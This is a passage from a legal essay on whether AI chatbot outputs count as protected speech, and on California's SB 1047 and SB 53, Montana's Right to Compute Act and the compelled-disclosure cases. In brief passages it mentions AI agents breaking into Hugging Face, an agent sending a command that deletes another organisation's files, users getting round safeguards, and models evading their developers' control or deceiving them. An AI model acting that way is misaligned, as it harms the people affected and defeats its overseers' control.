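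Barthold thinks a test of human choice is unworkable. Jackson Pollock didn't know where every drop of paint would land, and the parade organisers in *Hurley* had First Amendment protection even though they let in many groups without editing their messages. Barthold would ask only whether a human made some choice along the way and whether the end product is expressive. Chatbots easily pass this test, but so do a car's spoken navigation directions, and it would be odd if a law requiring those directions to be accurate raised a constitutional question. *Hurley* and *Moody* also concerned editors who arranged other people's speech, whereas a chatbot generates new text.

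*Moody* is most useful to a developer when the government wants to change a message the developer cares about. Barthold imagines a president who orders every chatbot to agree that the 2020 election was stolen, and a court should easily recognize that as an attack on editorial control. The argument is much weaker for outputs the developer was trying to prevent. AI companies already train their models to refuse requests for help with hacking or illegal weapons, so a law against the same outputs would hardly override an editorial judgement, even if it were expensive or badly drafted.

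### The user as speaker, and as reader

Sunstein argues that if the government forbids someone to create a text with AI, it is regulating a person, and the AI is only that person's instrument. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson similarly compare AI with the internet and social media, which people use to speak and which the First Amendment fully protects. The comparison is convincing when the user already knows what to say. If someone writes a letter criticising the mayor and asks a chatbot to fix the grammar, a ban on correcting such letters would restrict the letter-writer. The comparison is less convincing when someone asks the chatbot a question, because people don't usually ask questions to express an opinion.

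In that case the user is more like a reader, and Barthold considers the right to receive information the best argument for protection. His most useful precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law let the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont wanted to read a magazine from China and sued. The Supreme Court held that the card requirement limited his First Amendment rights, though the foreign publisher had no such rights. Barthold argues that if Americans can insist on receiving a hostile government's propaganda, they can also insist on receiving a chatbot's output.

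He also relies on *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court refused to let Los Angeles punish a bookseller for stocking an obscene book without knowing what was in it. A bookseller facing that risk would stock only the books he had read, and his customers would have fewer to choose from. Damages in a case like Garcia's could have the same effect. A company that fears being sued over one disastrous conversation may train its chatbot to avoid discussing sadness at all, even with users who would have found the conversation comforting.

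### Salib's answer: nobody is speaking

Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, goes through everyone who might claim the output as their speech and rejects each of them.

He first considers whether a model's outputs are its developer's speech. The makers of *Papers, Please*, a video game in which the player works as a border guard in a totalitarian state, designed the game to express their views on tyranny. Developers of a large language model, by contrast, want it to discuss almost anything. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which OpenAI's engineers probably have no views. Developers can train a model to be polite or kind, but this resembles raising a child. If a mother teaches her daughter kindness and the girl says that she loves Aunt Jennifer, the mother has not said so, and may dislike Aunt Jennifer.

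Salib argues that users aren't speaking either, because they want something they haven't already thought of. Suppose Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and Betty's poem mentions cream, which the traditional recipe doesn't contain. The mistake is Betty's, and it would be a chatbot's if Amber had asked a chatbot. If Amber then recites the poem in the street, she adopts it and it becomes her speech. The difference between producing words and adopting them matters to Salib because the safety laws he has in mind would restrict what a model can produce, not what people publish afterwards. He makes an exception for a user who asks a model to repeat an exact text.

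The model has no rights to assert. The First Amendment doesn't protect foreigners abroad, even though they can think, and a federal appeals court once ruled that it doesn't protect a talking cat. Conway used almost the same words about Character.AI. A company has free speech rights only to keep people from losing theirs when they form one, so it can't claim the output as its speech if no person can.

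The argument about users has a weakness, because a government can stop people from saying something by making sure they never receive a draft. A law against drafting speeches that oppose a war would restrict politicians, even though they can't adopt a speechwriter's draft until they've read it. The comparison isn't exact, since the speechwriter has rights too.

### What protection would remain

Salib doesn't conclude that the First Amendment is irrelevant. He proposes two weaker kinds of protection, one for listening and one for tools.

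His argument about listeners relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American professors had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak, but the government refused him a visa under a law that excluded advocates of communism. Mandel had no First Amendment rights. The professors had an interest in hearing him, but the Supreme Court held that the government could override it for a "legitimate and bona fide" reason. A law against dangerous outputs would easily pass that test.

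Sunstein thinks the case was really about immigration, where courts defer heavily to the government. Salib replies with two other cases. In *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), another immigration case, the Court gave strong protection to a foreign union organiser who already lived in the United States and so had free speech rights. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), which did not involve immigration, the Court let California stop journalists from interviewing particular prisoners face to face. Neither case is conclusive, because immigration law often treats residents better than people who are still outside the country, whether or not speech is involved, and courts defer to prison officials much as they defer to immigration officials. Neither kind of deference applies to someone reading at home, as Lamont was, and he won his case. Salib thinks Lamont's case was about privacy, because the card forced readers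 to identify themselves as dissidents. Privacy may partly explain the decision, but the Court described the right as belonging to the person who wanted to read.

*Kleindienst* would also allow more restriction than his argument requires. In that case, the Court upheld a law that singled people out for their political doctrines. If the same test applied to chatbots, a government with a plausible security reason might be able to stop them from explaining Marxism. He points out that the reason must be genuine, and that even a weak right to receive information may rule out "narrowly partisan or political" restrictions. Those limits offer little protection if chatbots become the main way people look things up.

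His second proposal is to treat outputs as tools for speech, like loudspeakers, so that rules on them would face intermediate scrutiny. He relies on *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Court let a city restrict where adult cinemas could open. The rule depended on what the cinemas showed, but its purpose was to prevent crime in the neighbourhood. The city was acting on a prediction, and he admits the evidence for it was far from certain. He argues that a rule against outputs that help people make chemical weapons is similar, because its purpose is to prevent mass death, not to suppress an idea.

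But the harm in *Renton* came from what happened around the cinemas, while weapon instructions cause harm when somebody reads and follows them. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor explained in *Boos v. Barry* (1988) that the effect of speech on its audience is not the kind of side effect at issue in *Renton*. The tool theory may still be right, but *Renton* gives it little support.

### Why he wants a weaker test

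Salib says this matters to him because a safety law can't just order developers to produce safe weights. Weights are unreadable, and nobody knows how to choose training data that guarantees a safe result. Regulators therefore have to let a company train a model and then test what it produces. They also have to act before release, because liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and no company could cover the damage from a pandemic.

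The rule also needs a margin of safety, because users find ways around safeguards that worked in the laboratory. Even a model that wrongly answers only 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests will answer about 100 out of a million. He would therefore let regulators intervene when a model gives instructions for tear gas or rat poison, since such a model can probably be tricked into describing something worse.

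Strict scrutiny makes this margin hard to defend. He thinks a law limited to the worst outputs, such as instructions for making the nerve agent VX, might survive, but he doubts that one covering rat poison would. The *Brandenburg* test would be no easier to satisfy, because it requires intent as well as imminence, and the developer doesn't intend the output.

The risk he fears is hypothetical, and his fear rests partly on tests and partly on forecasts. In one experiment, a system built on GPT-4 exploited 11 of 15 weaknesses in test websites. In a survey, AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at between 5% and 10%. He conceded in 2024 that no existing system was likely to cause large-scale destruction on its own. Barthold thinks the possibility of a superhuman AI that wants to harm people is too speculative to guide the law, and that giving the government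 more power over AI would only make such a system more dangerous.

Each of them has identified a bad consequence of the other's position. Full protection for outputs may make a sensible safety margin unlawful, while almost no protection may let a president rewrite what chatbots tell people about history. These consequences don't help a court decide who is speaking when a chatbot answers a question, but they do suggest that treating every output the same way would be a mistake, as three examples show.

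### An essay, a pathogen and a command

Suppose first that a state has banned essays arguing that the country should abolish its army, and someone asks a chatbot for one. The developer can say that the ban interferes with the range of opinions it wants its model to express. The user may want to publish the essay, and others may want to read it. Salib would say that the essay isn't yet anybody's protected speech. Even so, the ban should fail if a court treats the model as a tool, because intermediate scrutiny requires an interest unrelated to suppressing expression. The ban might survive under *Kleindienst*, which is a good reason not to apply *Kleindienst* to chatbots. Salib's theory is weakest on this example.

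Suppose next that someone asks for instructions for producing a dangerous pathogen. The editorial argument is weak here because the developer doesn't want its model to answer, and the user is asking for knowledge rather than expressing any. The argument from the reader's right is more serious, since the answer is information that somebody would still have to act on. Barthold's approach would lead to strict scrutiny, which the law might survive. Preventing mass death is a compelling interest, and he is open to the idea that a law forbidding chatbots to persuade minors to kill themselves could satisfy strict scrutiny. The two sides could therefore agree on banning the most dangerous instructions and disagree mainly about how much further the ban could go, such as whether it could cover routine laboratory techniques that are also useful to medical students. That would depend on the state's proof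 that the wider ban prevents harm, as the fate of California's video game law did.

In the third example, an AI agent sends a command to another organisation's computer, and the computer deletes its files. Nobody needs to read the command for it to work. The developer has not edited anything for an audience, the user has not told anyone anything, and there is no listener to inform. Unlike the essay and the instructions, which inform a reader, the command carries out an action. A law against such commands restricts speech no more than a law against picking locks does. The agents that broke into Hugging Face produced outputs of this kind.

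The difference lies in what happens to the output. A student can learn from a line of code that a model displays in a chat window, but if an agent sends the same line to a server, the server may run it. Barthold claims a right to read what agents write to each other on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. He may well have that right, but it doesn't include a right to have a computer carry out the commands they write.

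Some outputs both inform and act. An agent that publishes its user's political essay, for example, also sends commands to a website. A law against breaking into websites would apply to those commands without restricting speech, but a law against using agents to publish political essays would restrict the user's speech. Salib puts little weight on the difference between informing and acting, since his theory denies full protection to both. But legislators worried about autonomous systems could rely on that difference without first persuading a judge that nobody speaks through a chatbot.

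Character.AI's replies are like the essay, because any effect they had on Setzer came from his reading them. The free speech objection was therefore fairly strong in his case, but the harm, his death, had already occurred. The objection is much weaker for an agent that might one day shut down a power grid, but the government would have to rely on tests and forecasts to show the danger.

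## California's SB 1047 and Montana's right to compute: how legislators answered

In 2024 the California legislature passed a bill that would have made developers test their largest models for catastrophic dangers before release, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The following year Montana did nearly the opposite, making it harder for its officials to restrict computing.

### What SB 1047 required

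Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, applied to very few models. Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a "covered model" was one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, produced another covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have set the computation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have stayed, adjusted for inflation.

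The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as any of the following:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it
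- other grave harms of comparable severity.

SB 1047 didn't specify how many deaths count as mass casualties, but it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A developer could therefore defend a model by showing that a search engine was just as helpful. California had failed to make a similar comparison between video games and cartoons.

Before training a covered model, the developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for critical harm. It had to publish the protocol but could redact trade secrets and anything that might endanger the public. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add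 safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. The attorney general could have sought a penalty for a violation that caused injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums are $10 million and $30 million.

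Legislators had softened the bill considerably by this point. In April, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, opposed a version that required a "positive safety determination" before training, when there was no model to test. The June version required "reasonable assurance" instead, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It would also have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' yearly certifications and, from 2028, barred developers from releasing a covered model without a certificate from an accredited auditor. The final text required only reasonable care, a familiar standard from negligence law. It dropped the division, the auditor's certificate and the threat of prosecution for perjury over a false certification.

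The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the AI company Anthropic, in a July letter to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, proposed that the bill hold companies responsible for causing catastrophes rather than enforce the rules before any harm. Wiener said his August amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. But the final text listed injunctions separately from penalties and did not make injunctions depend on harm, so the attorney general could perhaps have asked a judge to block a release before any harm occurred.

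### Why open-weight models were harder to release

Developers of open-weight models would have found these duties hardest to meet, although none of the duties singled them out. A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer cut off dangerous users, who may be able to undo the model's safety training. The bill required developers to test for "post-training modifications", including the removal of safeguards, and to consider "derivatives", which included unmodified copies and many altered versions.

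Suppose testers find that a model helps them attack a simulated power grid in 40 of 100 attempts without safeguards, but in only 1 of 100 with them. A developer that sells access through an API could argue that the lower figure is the relevant one. A developer that wants to publish the weights would have to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, so the higher figure is more realistic. The same model could therefore be lawful as a service and unlawful as a download. This reflects a real difference in risk, but it also means that the developer of a sufficiently capable open-weight model might be unable to comply, however careful it is.

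Critics focused on the shutdown duty, which turned out to be a smaller problem. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, warned in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that nobody would build a business on a model that its developer could switch off at any time. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* pointed out that developers lose control of a model once others download it. Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that the duty ended when a developer no longer possessed the model.

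The wording was less clear than he claimed. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had noticed that the shutdown duty applied to derivatives only if the developer controlled them, but had no such limit for covered models themselves. The final text resolved this by adding the same limit for covered models.

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which support open models, compared developers to the maker of a word processor, who can't guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. This is a good argument against holding developers responsible for every misuse, but it is weaker against the bill's final text, which covered only enormous harms and excluded information that was easy to find elsewhere. The bill was concerned with models that make a real difference to an attacker, and a word processor adds almost nothing to a kidnapper's abilities.

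### Three different complaints

Opponents said that the harms were hypothetical and that the bill would hold back innovation, usually making the two complaints together. They seldom said that it restricted speech.

In a joint letter, NetChoice (2024), a trade association of internet companies, TechFreedom, the R Street Institute and five other groups called the harms "entirely theoretical". They wrote that nobody had misused a general-purpose model to cause mass casualties, which is a strange objection to a bill intended to prevent the first such case. They also cited research concluding that language models pose no existential threat because they can't acquire new skills independently. But a model doesn't have to learn independently to help a person make a weapon, the harm the groups had just quoted from the bill.

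Lofgren's version was better. She contrasted "hypothetical existential risks" with demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes, and she argued that the science of testing models was still at an early stage. Without standard tests, a developer could hardly be confident that its model was safe enough to release, and the state would have struggled to prove that it wasn't. But she was wrong that the bill required companies to follow guidance that did not yet exist. It only required them to consider relevant guidance, as The Nation (2024) pointed out when members of Congress repeated the claim.

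Targeting the harms that Lofgren preferred would also have led California into more trouble with the First Amendment. Misinformation and deepfakes are easy to document, but they do harm through what they communicate, so laws against them restrict speech more directly. Better evidence of harm doesn't make such laws safer in court. Wiener listed bills to show that the legislature had not ignored these harms, and two of them covered deceptive election material, the subject of *Kohls v. Bonta*.

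The opponents' letters mostly argued that the bill would harm innovation. SIIA and CTA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), from two technology trade associations, predicted that it would damage innovation, California's economy and national security. Lofgren expected developers to stop releasing open models if they could be liable for what strangers did with them. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the limits would soon affect start-ups, because the computation used to train AI models was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, a developer whose largest model had used 3 × 10^25 operations would pass the bill's threshold of 10^26 in about ten months. But the bill covered a model only if the computing power also cost more than $100 million, so falling prices would have brought some models back below the cost threshold.

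In its letter, the firm also objected on constitutional grounds, arguing that the bill interfered with trade between states and was too vague, but it did not raise the free speech objection. It cited *Reno v. ACLU*, the Supreme Court's 1997 decision on indecent material online, only to argue that unclear laws discourage people from acting. The chief legal officer, who signed the letter, was plainly looking for constitutional problems and still left the speech argument out, so he may not have thought it was among his best.

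In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the trade group Chamber of Progress called the bill a "prior restraint on the creation of speech", meaning code. It claimed that the Supreme Court had consistently recognised programming languages as protected speech, citing *Reno* and *Brown*, but neither case was about programming languages. The rulings that protected source code came from lower courts, and whether they extend to model weights is disputed.

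The group was attacking an early version of the bill, which required developers to certify a model's safety before training it. That requirement resembles a prior restraint more than the final bill does, but developers issued the certificate themselves and did not need an official's permission. Supporters emphasised this point. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill the "bare minimum" and noted that it had no licensing regime. An injunction against a particular release would be a more plausible example of prior restraint, if the release counts as speech.

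SB 1047 would have required companies to publish a safety protocol. This was the bill's most obvious speech requirement, but Chamber of Progress did not object to the bill as compelled speech. California included similar requirements in SB 53, the narrower law it passed in 2025.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September without mentioning the First Amendment. He came closest when he praised California's "free-spirited cultivation of intellectual freedom". Lofgren's letter did not mention free speech either, though someone may have raised the issue in private.

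Newsom did not simply accept that the harms were too hypothetical to regulate. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He objected mainly that the bill used a model's size to measure its danger. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the ones it covered, while a large model would face strict rules even if people used it only for basic tasks. He wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He didn't explain the phrase, but he presumably meant evidence about what models could do and how quickly they were improving.

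A challenger might have used the point about small models in court. In *Brown*, Justice Scalia faulted California's law for ignoring other media with the same alleged effects. But the omission of small models would matter less under intermediate scrutiny, and covering them would have burdened many more developers, including those least able to pay for testing. Cost and computation are crude measures of danger, but they are among the few things anyone can measure before a model exists.

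### Thought experiments or tests?

SB 1047's findings would not have satisfied a judge who wanted evidence. They stated only that future AI "may also have the potential" to create new threats, including by helping to spread weapons of mass destruction. Wiener gave a fuller account in his reply to Lofgren, describing people using models to create new pathogens or shut down the electric grid. He said "Terminator" scenarios were not the bill's focus. He quoted an expert who had tested one model intensively and thought such tools had gone from terrible to "quite good" within a year. He also quoted Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist, who expected that models could soon create novel pathogens.

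These risks were still hypothetical, but Wiener had inferred them from early tests and expert forecasts rather than a thought experiment. The tests he cited were not very informative, because an expert's impression that a model has become good at biology doesn't show how much the model would help someone who already has a textbook. Wiener reported no comparison with people who worked without a model.

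The Assembly committee's analysis was more speculative. The committee described the models covered by the bill as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist" and praised the bill as a framework for oversight when a loss of control might end in human extinction. A challenger would certainly have quoted this analysis. California could have replied, as the federal government did in the TikTok case, that its better-supported reason was enough, but it would have had to persuade the court that legislators would have passed the bill for that reason alone.

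SB 1047's provisions depended much less on speculation than its supporters' rhetoric did. They required developers to run tests based on the size of their models, without declaring any model dangerous, and allowed the release of any model that posed no unreasonable risk. A story like the paperclip maximiser might explain why legislators worried about models acting by themselves, but it could not show that a particular model was too dangerous to release. Even for autonomous models, the bill focused on mass casualties or very expensive damage. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would fit its definition of a reportable safety incident better than its definition of a critical harm.

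### The case that it would survive intermediate scrutiny

Salib and colleagues defended the version of SB 1047 that the Senate passed in May 2024 against free speech objections, though they disagreed among themselves about whether it was good policy. They argued that even if model weights or outputs are partly expressive, a court should apply intermediate scrutiny because the bill targeted what models do. They thought the bill would easily survive that scrutiny. The Supreme Court has accepted preserving broadcast television and preventing petty crime as substantial interests, so they reasoned that preventing mass death must be one too. They also considered the bill narrow enough because it was limited to hazardous capabilities.

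Their television example is of limited help. In the first *Turner* case, the Court accepted that interest but still refused to uphold the law for lack of evidence. Salib and colleagues establish that California had an important interest but say very little about the state's evidence. A court that followed *Turner* would have wanted to know how likely the feared attacks were and how far testing would reduce them.

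A challenger could also have disputed the choice of test, because part of the bill sounds like a restriction on content. The definition of critical harm included cyberattacks for which a model gave "precise instructions", and applying the exclusion for public information required examining the model's output. The state's best answer would have been that the rest of the definition covered what models did, and that the same duties applied to models that produce no sentences, such as those that design proteins.

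Salib and colleagues add that the dangerous capabilities would probably fall within kinds of speech the Court already lets governments restrict, such as speech integral to a crime or material support for foreign terrorists. This is their least convincing argument, because publishing a general-purpose model is not part of any particular crime, and the material support ruling concerned people who wanted to work with specific groups on a government list.

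They concede that the bill would fail even intermediate scrutiny if officials rejected every safety certificate without reading it or deliberately set standards that no developer could meet. By August legislators had removed the certificates that developers would have submitted to the Frontier Model Division, so the first problem could no longer arise. A judge could still have made the standard impossible to meet by treating any measurable risk as unreasonable.

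A standard that is unintentionally impossible to meet raises a harder question. Salib and colleagues admit that a developer who could not rule out hazardous capabilities probably could not take the required precautions and still publish the weights. They regard that as a valid safety rule, not a ban on openness. A court might agree if researchers could study the model well enough through an API. If they could not, the developer could reasonably argue that the rule burdened more speech than necessary, though the state could point out that no partial measure works once a dangerous file is public.

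### Montana writes strict scrutiny into a statute

Montana's governor signed the Right to Compute Act on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the government may restrict people's ability to "privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes" only if the restrictions are "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to serve a compelling government interest.

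The Montana act's standard is close to strict scrutiny, and the word "demonstrably" makes the need for evidence explicit. Under the act's definition, a compelling interest must also be one that the government can't achieve "through less restrictive means". Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, and the act treats permits and tests as government actions. A Montana agency that wanted to license the training of AI models would therefore have to justify the scheme under this standard.

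The act names four compelling interests, and says that there may be others:

- making sure that AI-controlled critical infrastructure has a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- preventing or stopping nuisances from data centres, such as excessive noise.

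Montana's law also does not change intellectual property law. Its list of government interests does not include preventing catastrophic misuse, but a court would very probably accept preventing a biological attack as an interest of the highest order. The state would still have to prove that its restriction was necessary.

Montana's act has its own safety rule for critical infrastructure. An organisation that lets a "critical" AI system control all or part of a facility must develop a reasonable risk management policy and take account of a recognised standard, such as the framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan it has already prepared under federal rules is enough. The policy is due only after the organisation deploys the system, and the act sets no penalty for failing to write one. An earlier draft of the bill would have required the ability to disable the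 system, which is more useful in an emergency than a document.

The act also defines "critical AI system" narrowly. The definition covers systems that make or substantially influence a "consequential decision", a term the act doesn't define. It excludes technology that answers questions or generates content in natural language, if an acceptable use policy forbids unlawful content. An operator might argue that this exempts a chatbot that advises engineers at a power station, even if they usually follow its advice.

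How much the act protects depends on an awkward clause in its main sentence, about restrictions on computing "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". On a broad reading, every restriction on lawful computing infringes those rights, so the demanding test always applies. On a narrow reading, a challenger must first prove that the restriction infringes property or expression, which reopens the argument over whether weights are speech. The legislature's findings support the broad reading, since they describe a fundamental right to own and use technological tools. But that reading could subject a rule about the reliability of hospital spam filters to something like strict scrutiny, the same absurd result that made Paradis's theory of model weights hard to accept.

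The broad reading would protect developers more than the free speech objection could, because a company could rely on property rights without having to persuade a judge that training a model is expression. However, the act binds only Montana's state and local governments and does not displace federal law. A later Montana legislature could also repeal it or make an exception, so it is likely to restrain agencies and city councils more than the legislature itself, unless the state's courts decide that the Montana constitution contains the same right.

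### Who has to prove what, and when

Both measures require the government to prove something in court, but they differ on who must produce evidence before a dispute gets there.

| Stage | SB 1047 | Montana's act |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The developer writes a safety protocol and a plan for testing. | The developer owes no evidence. |
| Before release | The developer tests the model and judges whether an unreasonable risk remains. | The developer owes no evidence. |
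| In court | The attorney general proves a violation and, to obtain a penalty, harm or an imminent threat. | The government proves that its restriction is necessary and narrowly tailored. |

Montana's act doesn't expressly assign the burden of proof, but its requirement that restrictions be "demonstrably necessary" would mean little if challengers had to prove them unnecessary.

The difference matters most when nobody yet knows whether a model is dangerous. SB 1047 would have required the developer to find out. If the tests were inconclusive, the developer could have released the model and defended its judgement later, but the attorney general could have demanded the unredacted protocol and the auditor's report. A cautious company might therefore have withheld a harmless model, as opponents feared.

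A Montana agency that wanted to require the same tests would first have to demonstrate that the requirement was necessary. The best evidence would be the test results, but the agency couldn't yet compel anyone to run the tests. It could argue that a duty to test is a milder restriction than a ban, and a sympathetic judge might accept weaker evidence for that reason. Otherwise it would have to wait for an accident or rely on results that developers had published voluntarily or under another government's law.

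## Disclosure laws for AI developers and the xAI lawsuits

California already makes large developers publish some of the evidence that a Montana agency would need. SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the biggest companies to explain what they have done about catastrophic risk, but doesn't stop anyone from releasing a model. New York and Illinois have also chosen disclosure. These laws burden developers much less than SB 1047 would have. In one respect they are easier to challenge, because a duty to publish a report is plainly a duty to speak, whereas a developer who challenges a limit on releasing models must first show that a release is speech.

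### From stopping releases to requiring reports

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended more openness from developers, partly to give the state better evidence for any later rules. Senator Wiener rewrote SB 53 along those lines, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that replaced this approach with one close to California's.

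Disclosure is politically easier because no official has to decide whether a model is safe. It also suits hypothetical risks, because a state that can't yet prove a danger can at least find out what developers know about it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports AI regulation, calls disclosure the "lightest touch" form of regulation.

SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

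- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, by a model without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces these risks. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

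SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't require the outside audit that SB 1047 would have required, but a large developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators. Its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so a developer would have to report a similar one only if the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

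New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Its penalties rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* groups the transparency measures in Illinois's SB 315 with those in the California and New York laws because one theory of compelled speech could threaten all three.

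### When a state can make a company speak

The Supreme Court set out the most lenient rule for compelled disclosure in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Ohio, had advertised that women injured by a contraceptive device would owe him no fees if they lost their cases. Ohio disciplined him partly for not mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court upheld that part of the discipline because an advertiser has little interest in withholding facts about his own services. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

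Courts usually review other rules on commercial speech under a form of intermediate scrutiny from *Central Hudson v. Public Service Commission* (1980). The state must show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. If the compelled speech isn't commercial, courts normally apply strict scrutiny. A company that challenges a disclosure law will therefore try to show that the law compels noncommercial speech.

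Two rulings from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, show how a warning about an uncertain danger can pass or fail under *Zauderer*. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the court let the city require shops to tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. The city didn't have to prove that phones cause illness, because the notice accurately described the guidelines. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the court rejected California's cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate. One international agency had classified the chemical as probably carcinogenic, but other regulators disagreed, so the warning was too controversial to qualify under *Zauderer*. A state can apparently require an accurate statement about a disputed danger more easily than one that takes a side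 in the dispute.

The Ninth Circuit was stricter in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had ordered large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about posts in each. The state argued that the reports merely informed users about a product. The court found that they were likely noncommercial speech because they made a company take a position on controversial subjects. It distinguished a company's existing terms of service, which might be commercial speech, from the company's opinions about those terms and its reasons for them. The court applied strict scrutiny and ruled that X Corp. would probably win.

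*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a different case from the 2025 social media ruling of the same name, is a closer precedent for laws about risk. California required online businesses to assess whether their services could harm children, including by exposing them to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the danger. The attorney general could ask for the assessments but had to keep them confidential. The Ninth Circuit still treated them as compelled speech, because businesses had to give their opinions on what might harm children. It also worried that the plans would enlist companies to censor lawful material for the state. Confidentiality alone would therefore not defeat a free speech challenge to the summaries that developers send to California's emergency office.

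### The climate ruling

The most relevant precedent for the catastrophic-risk laws is now *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on 9 November 2026. Business groups had challenged two California climate laws. SB 253 requires companies with revenue above $1 billion to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires those with revenue above $500 million to report their climate-related financial risks.

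The emissions law divides the emissions a company must report into three "scopes". Scope 1 covers sources the company owns or controls, Scope 2 covers the energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers emissions by others, such as its suppliers and customers. The majority treated Scope 1 and 2 disclosures as commercial speech because they are facts about the company's own operations and matter to investors. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority compared these disclosures to "product warnings in capital markets". It applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether *Zauderer* was the right test, and relied on studies in which mandatory reporting had cut emissions by about 7% to 8%.

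The judges ruled that Scope 3 was likely unconstitutional because the conduct of so many third parties was too loosely connected to the company's own business. They reached the same result for SB 261, which, as Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains, made companies predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judge how climate change should influence their plans. The court treated these disclosures as value-laden speech on a politically contested subject rather than ordinary economic information.

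Judge Bennett, dissenting in part, would have blocked the entire emissions law. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports his view that emissions figures don't become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful. The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, so both sides can still present more evidence. The trial judge also has to decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3.

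### Is a catastrophic risk assessment fact or opinion?

It is usually both. For example, a developer's SB 53 report on a new model might contain the four statements below, and a court could treat each differently.

| Statement in the report | Kind of statement | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
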